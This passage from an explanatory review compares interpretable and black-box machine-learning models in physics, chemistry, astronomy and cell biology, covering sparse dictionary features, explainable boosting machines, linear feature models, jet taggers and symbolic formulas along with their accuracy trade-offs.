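In one simulation, the total activity of the best-matching feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy over time, but many other features also correlated with enstrophy. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald shuffled the enstrophy values in time to estimate the correlations expected by chance, and set a significance threshold of 0.30. About 10% of all features exceeded it (6% according to a figure caption in the same paper), which would make up to about 2,000 features candidates for one quantity.

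The threshold is probably too lenient. Viscosity gradually damps the swirling, so any feature whose activity also declines during the simulation will correlate with enstrophy, whatever it represents. Shuffling destroys this shared trend and so underestimates the correlations expected by chance. Shifting one series in time relative to the other would keep each series smooth and give a stricter control.

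Maps of where the features fire don't clearly show what the features represent. Feature 8245 fired in the same vertical bands of fluid early in two simulations, one with a fifth of the other's viscosity, but the resemblance disappeared at later time steps. Other features followed one side of a boundary between fluid layers for a while and then faded or moved. Vortices of similar shape did not reliably activate the same features, and in a third simulation even the top features formed no coherent pattern. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald caution that their tools may be at fault, since they studied only one layer of the model with one type of dictionary.

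Enstrophy is also harder for a sparse dictionary to capture than GraphCast's cyclones, because every flow has some enstrophy and it is summed over the whole area. Looking for individual vortices might be a fairer test. Still, human-defined inputs don't guarantee interpretable internals. The clearest textbook quantity in any of these models of motion is the energy that Bao found in a network trained on pixels, although that network modeled a pendulum, which has only two state variables, compared with thousands in a fluid simulation.

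Rosenfeld and Sonnewald observed Walrus's features without altering them. In *Physics Steering* (2025), Fear and colleagues applied steering vectors to the same model and reported causal control over physical concepts. Both results can be right, since a direction built for a chosen concept can change the output even when a dictionary splits that concept among hundreds of features.

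## What is gained and lost by keeping a model in human terms?

Walrus receives only variables that physicists defined, yet most of its features are hard to name. Some researchers therefore restrict the model as well as its inputs, so that a person can follow the steps from the features to the answer. Comparing such models with ordinary networks on the same task shows how much performance is lost by making a model legible.

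### Adding up one feature at a time

An additive model rules out complicated combinations of features. It has the form

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …,

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the features, and each function can have any shape. A plot of f₁ against x₁ shows everything that x₁ contributes. For a yes-or-no question, the sum is usually the log odds, which is the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". An explainable boosting machine (EBM) learns these curves from data and adds terms for some pairs of features, which people can read from a coloured map.

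An EBM needs a table of features, so using one on images requires first turning them into numerical features. In *Automation of quantum dot measurement analysis via explainable machine learning*, Schug, Kovach and colleagues (2024) did this for quantum dots, tiny islands of electrons that could serve as the basic units of a quantum computer. To tune a device, physicists vary the voltages on two of its electrodes and plot the current. A striped triangle in the plot is a good sign because it means current is flowing in an isolated channel.

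They described 902 of these plots in two ways. First, they used Gabor filters, which respond to stripes of a given width and direction. Second, they fitted a crude synthetic picture of a horizontal wall, a vertical wall and a diagonal region to each plot, and recorded the best-fitting positions and brightnesses and the remaining error.

Suppose that an EBM scores one plot as follows. The numbers are invented, and the pair terms are left out.

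| Feature | Contribution to the log odds of "good" |
|---|---|
| Starting value (most plots are bad) | −1.2 |
| Strong diagonal stripes | +2.0 |
| Diagonal boundary at 50 | +1.0 |
| Moderate fitting error | +0.6 |
| Position of the horizontal wall | −0.4 |
| Total | +2.0 |

Log odds of 2.0 correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88. If the boundary were at 20 and contributed −1.5, the total would be −0.5 and the probability 0.38. In the real model, a boundary between about 35 and 85 counts in favour of "good".

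The stripe filters gave an accuracy of 92.5%, the fitted shapes 90.5%, and the shapes plus the single best filter 91.7%. Calling every plot bad would give 77%. The fitted shapes were slightly less accurate but more useful, because a physicist can use the boundaries to choose the next voltages, whereas a filter shows only that there are diagonal stripes. The study compares sets of features but doesn't include a neural network, so it doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by using an EBM instead.

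Even an EBM's curves need careful reading when features are correlated. If two features always have the same value x, contributions of 2x and 0 give the same predictions as contributions of x and x. Schug and colleagues saw a mild version of this when adding the stripe filter slightly changed the boundary's curve. A curve therefore shows how this model uses a feature, which may differ from the feature's role in nature.

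#### Rare vortices in cold atoms

In *Extending Explainable Boosting Machines to Scientific Image Data*, an earlier study of clouds of very cold atoms, Schug, Yerramreddy and colleagues (2023) did compare EBMs with networks. They classified images of solitons, solitary waves that appear as a dark dip across the cloud. Some dips cross only part of the cloud, and a few are vortices. A program fitted one Gabor filter to each dip and measured the filter's response in the dip's four quarters.

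The EBM's map for a pair of quarters suggested that the balance between them mattered for vortices, so the researchers added ratios of quarters as new features. Accuracy rose from 84.8% to 88.0%. Being able to see what to try next is a practical benefit of a legible model. Adding the parameters of curves that physicists had already fitted to the dips raised accuracy to 92.8%.

| Model | Accuracy | Share of vortices found | Share of "vortex" answers that were right |
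|---|---|---|---|
| EBM with all features | 92.8% | 44.5% | 87.5% |
| Network built on an autoencoder | 91.9% | 96.6% | 62.3% |
| Plain convolutional network | 86.9% | 43.8% | 26.8% |

The EBM seems to lose no overall accuracy, but only 66 of the 3,091 images show vortices, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model finds them. The EBM found about 29 of the 66 with about 4 false alarms, while the autoencoder network found about 64 with nearly 40 false alarms. Someone looking for rare events would probably prefer the network and check its answers by eye. Lowering the EBM's threshold would find more vortices, but the paper doesn't report how many false alarms that would cause.

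The explanations also partly reflect choices made before training. Schug and colleagues flipped the images of the "bottom partial" class to match the "top partial" class. The EBM then relied on a dip's vertical position to recognise partial solitons, which they describe as matching intuition because partial solitons lie in the upper half of the cloud.

### Within and beyond the training data

Muckley, Saal and colleagues (2023) tested a more drastic simplification, in which a straight line predicts the target from a single feature. A program built candidate features by raising columns of a table to various powers or taking their logarithms, then multiplying two to five of these terms. It tried 500,000 random products and kept the one that correlated best with the target on a validation set. For the heat capacity of organic molecules, one selected feature was the square root of a molecule's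 lowest possible vibrational energy, divided by the cube root of a constant that describes its rotation. This makes physical sense because molecules store heat by vibrating and rotating.

Researchers compared linear models with random forests (averages of many decision trees) and neural networks on nine datasets, ranging from melting points to the weights of fish. On cases similar to the training data, the linear models' average error was twice that of the more complex models. The researchers then grouped similar cases into clusters and tested each model on a cluster left out of training. On this harder test, the linear models' error was only 5% higher than that of the complex models, and the linear models were more accurate in about 40% of the tasks.

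How much accuracy a simple model loses therefore depends on what it is used for. Materials scientists often want predictions for compounds unlike any they have measured, and for such compounds the black-box models lost most of their advantage. One likely reason is that a random forest averages values from its training data, so it can't predict anything above the highest of them, while a linear model can.

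The comparison somewhat favours the lines. The black boxes used default settings, and tuning might have improved them. In the harder test, the program also chose its feature using a validation cluster separate from the training data. The black boxes given only the original columns had no data from that region, which gave the lines an advantage. All the inputs were curated tables, so the results don't show how the lines would compare with a network trained on raw data.

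### A top-quark tagger built from observables

Jet physicists have compared designed observables with less processed inputs. In *Jet Classification Using High-Level Features from Anatomy of Top Jets*, Furuichi, Lim and Nojiri (2023) built a top-quark tagger in which a neural network combines only designed observables, including masses and momenta, energy correlations, particle counts and measures of the jet's shape. They compared it with a reduced Particle Transformer that received the energy deposits themselves, on a grid with cells 0.1 wide in angle.

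The table gives the AUC for jets from two simulators. It also gives the background rejection, which is the number of background jets divided by the number the tagger wrongly accepts when it is set to accept half of the top-quark jets.

| Inputs | AUC, Pythia | Rejection, Pythia | AUC, Herwig | Rejection, Herwig |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observables without particle counts or shape measures | 0.941 | 80.7 | 0.925 | 56.0 |
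| All observables | 0.943 | 85.7 | 0.928 | 61.3 |
| Energy deposits (Particle Transformer) | 0.944 | 90.5 | 0.929 | 62.6 |

On Pythia jets, the model using the full set of observables lets through about 1,167 of every 100,000 background jets, compared with 1,105 for the transformer. The first row leaves out the observables that standard calculations can't reliably predict, so it shows how much performance is lost under that restriction.

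These figures come from the best of several training runs. When Furuichi and colleagues retrained both taggers on resampled data, every difference between them was less than three standard deviations. The observable-based tagger's results also varied less in most tests. For instance, its AUC for distinguishing Pythia background jets from Herwig ones had a standard deviation of 0.0006, compared with 0.004 for the transformer.

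The AUC gap was largest for identifying which simulator had produced a top jet, where the transformer scored 0.627 and the observables scored 0.605. Some of the information the observables miss therefore seems to be about the simulator, as with the quark–gluon tagger. The coarse grid removed fine detail from both taggers' inputs, so the performance gap may not be as small with finer-grained data.

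### Can named features be as opaque as pixels?

A model can be hard to understand even when each of its inputs has a definition. To measure a jet's shape, Furuichi and colleagues draw a disc around each particle and record the total area covered, the perimeter, and the number of separate pieces minus the number of holes. Repeating these three measurements for ten disc sizes and five momentum thresholds gives 150 numbers. The particle counts, the masses and momenta, and the properties of smaller jets inside the main one bring the total to more than 260, even without the energy correlations. The jet covers about 314 cells of the grid, so the list of observables is nearly as long as a list of its pixels.

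Many of these numbers are also redundant. At the smallest disc size, no discs overlap, so for N particles the area is NπR², the perimeter is 2πRN and the number of pieces is N. All three are multiples of the particle count, so it would be meaningless to ask which of them the tagger relies on. The quark–gluon study showed that rankings based on Shapley values are unreliable for correlated inputs like these.

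Furuichi and colleagues defend designed observables on the grounds that physicists can tell from them which distributions to calibrate. A physicist can plot the jet mass in real and simulated collisions and correct the simulation where the two disagree. To do the same for an unnamed direction in a network, the physicist would first have to work out how to measure it in both sets of collisions.

This defence works best for short lists of observables, because a tagger depends on how its inputs vary together, and that is harder to check as the list grows. With ten bins for each observable, checking three jointly takes 1,000 cells, which a large sample of jets can fill, but checking 150 would take 10¹⁵⁰. A short list needn't reduce accuracy much. Seven observables matched the image network for W bosons, and in the top-quark study, the masses, momenta and energy correlations alone gave an AUC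 of 0.936. But the argument about calibration hasn't been tested on real jets, because the study used only simulated ones.

### Physics in the wiring

*KIGNet* (Islam, Khan and colleagues, 2025) puts human concepts into the architecture instead. The network receives a list of particles and links each one to its three nearest neighbours. It makes four copies of this graph and weights the links in each copy by a different quantity describing a pair of particles, such as their angle or combined mass. Rai and Ganguly's top-quark tagger also received these four quantities. A separate branch of the network turns each copy into 64 numbers, and the last layers combine the four sets.

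KIGNet's average AUC over nine kinds of jet is 0.966, compared with 0.988 for the Particle Transformer. This gap doesn't measure the effect of the design alone, because KIGNet trained on one million jets and the transformer on 100 million. Islam and colleagues report an accuracy of 95.1% for KIGNet, against 86.1% for the transformer, but these figures probably aren't comparable. KIGNet's figure is an average over yes-or-no questions such as "Is this jet from a W boson?", and with ten equally common classes, always answering "no" would score 90%.

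To explain the network's decisions, the researchers multiplied each branch's activations by the output's sensitivity to them. By this measure, angle and relative momentum account for 76% of the total, as the theory of jets would suggest. When they retrained the network without each quantity in turn, the quantities ranked in a different order.

| Quantity | Share of importance | Fall in accuracy without it (percentage points) |
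|---|---|---|
| Angle | 40.7% | 0.45 |
| Relative transverse momentum | 35.7% | 0.42 |
| Momentum sharing | 14.1% | 0.82 |
| Combined mass | 9.5% | 0.70 |

The two quantities with the highest importance scores do the least harm when removed. The measures can disagree because a retrained network may use the other quantities to make up for a missing one, and differences this small could also be training noise. Still, the 76% figure is weak evidence that KIGNet depends on those two quantities.

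The branches' names also describe only part of what the branches can compute. Every branch receives all 16 properties of each particle, including momentum and energy, so the "angle" branch can compute much more than angles. Its 64 activations are as hard to interpret as those of any other network.

### Spectra already have readable axes

Spectra-Scope, a toolkit from the Toyota Research Institute, uses simpler models. It converts a spectrum into features, for instance by fitting short polynomial curves to pieces of it, and passes them to a random forest or a sparse linear model. The sparse model fits a coefficient to every feature, drops the features with small coefficients, then fits again and drops more.

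*Spectra-Scope* (Johnson, Fajardo and colleagues, 2026) includes a test that predicts the sugar content of wine grapes from visible and near-infrared light. The sparse model kept 31 of 157 polynomial features, many of them near known absorption bands, including a water band at about 970 nanometres and a sugar band at about 1,200. It also gave good results with the preprocessed spectrum itself, keeping 88 of 899 intensities, each at a wavelength that a chemist can look up. Data close to the instrument's output can therefore produce a legible model when the instrument's axes have physical meaning, which pixel positions in a galaxy image mostly lack.

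In another test, the random forest predicted the distance between atoms in titanium oxides from simulated X-ray spectra. Its error was 0.045 ångströms with raw intensities and 0.035 with the first ten PCA components. The most accurate features were the PCA components, which mix the whole spectrum and are harder to name than single energies. Johnson and colleagues cite an earlier study of nickel oxides that found the reverse, with errors of 0.009 for raw intensities and 0.020 for PCA. They tested no neural networks, and they expect designed features to help most when there are only hundreds or thousands of examples.

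### Starting from images and ending with a formula

Two other methods let a network learn its own features from images, then force the final step to be simple. In *Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks*, Wu (2025) added one operation to a standard image network. Just before the output, the network has 512 features for each galaxy. The new operation keeps only the four largest, like the TopK step in a sparse autoencoder, and the prediction is a weighted sum of those four. The operation is applied during training, so the network has to learn sparse features from the start.

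Wu trained it to predict how rich a galaxy's gas is in heavy elements. With two features, it had a typical error of 0.087 dex, compared with 0.085 for an ordinary network. (A dex is a factor of ten, so both errors are about 22%.) Applying PCA to an ordinary network after training gave larger errors, 0.175 dex with two components and 0.092 with eight. When the task was to identify galaxies with an active black hole at the centre, a simple classifier using four sparse features was right 85% of the time, compared with 89% for a highly tuned network.

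One of the two features responds to red galaxies with bright cores and raises the prediction, while the other responds to blue discs seen edge-on and lowers it. Wu links the second to a known observational bias. The survey's optical fibres catch more light from a disc's metal-poor outskirts when the disc is edge-on, so the measured value depends partly on the viewing angle. An astronomer who sees this feature knows to correct for the bias. An ordinary network would probably have learned the bias too, but in a less visible form.

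The output is a weighted sum of the features, so they automatically pass the test of whether the model uses them. But they may explain less than the short equation suggests. The earlier layers could compute the answer in a way people can't interpret, then output it as one feature for "high" and another for "low". The two features are also active in 99.6% and 87.9% of galaxies, so they behave more like two continuous scales than like rare concepts.

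#### Dividing cells

In *Discovering interpretable models of scientific image data with deep learning*, Soelistyo and Lowe (2024) went further and replaced the final classifier with a formula. The task was to tell whether a cell was in metaphase, when its chromosomes line up before division, or in interphase, the period between divisions. First, an autoencoder learned without labels to compress images of cells into 32 numbers. Two of these tracked the size of the central cell's chromatin (its DNA and the attached proteins), and two tracked how elongated it was. Ten sparse networks then learned to classify the cells, and all ten kept exactly these four numbers. Finally, symbolic regression turned the four into formulas, of which the best compromise between accuracy and simplicity was

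score = z₂₉(z₁₇² + z₂₁²) − exp(exp(z₃)),

where a positive score means metaphase. The chromatin is smaller when z₂₉ is high or z₃ is low, and more elongated when z₁₇ and z₂₁ are far from zero. For z₂₉ = 1, z₁₇ = 2, z₂₁ = 1 and z₃ = −1, the score is 5 − 1.4 = 3.6, so the cell is in metaphase. Raising z₃ to 1 makes the score 5 − 15.2 = −10.2, which means interphase. If the chromatin is perfectly round, the first term is zero and the answer is always interphase.

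| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 99.7% |
| Autoencoder and dense classifier | 99.0% |
| Autoencoder and sparse classifier | 97.0% |
| Autoencoder and formula | 97.4% |

The formulas keep about 98% of the ordinary network's accuracy but make nearly nine times as many mistakes, 26 per thousand cells instead of 3. Some of the lost accuracy may not be worth having. Soelistyo and Lowe could reverse the network's answer by changing only the neighbouring cells. Dividing cells tend to be large and push their neighbours away, so crowding is a useful clue to a cell's stage, but it isn't part of what defines the stage. The formula can't use this shortcut because none of its four variables describes the neighbours.

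A biologist can check the formula by hand, but its four variables come from a neural network with many layers. The variables' names are only as reliable as the researchers' interpretation of the images the autoencoder produces when one variable changes. Soelistyo and Lowe also chose a fairly easy problem, since a trained person can tell the two stages apart by eye. If a treatment changed cells in ways biologists can't describe, finding and naming the variables would be the hard part.
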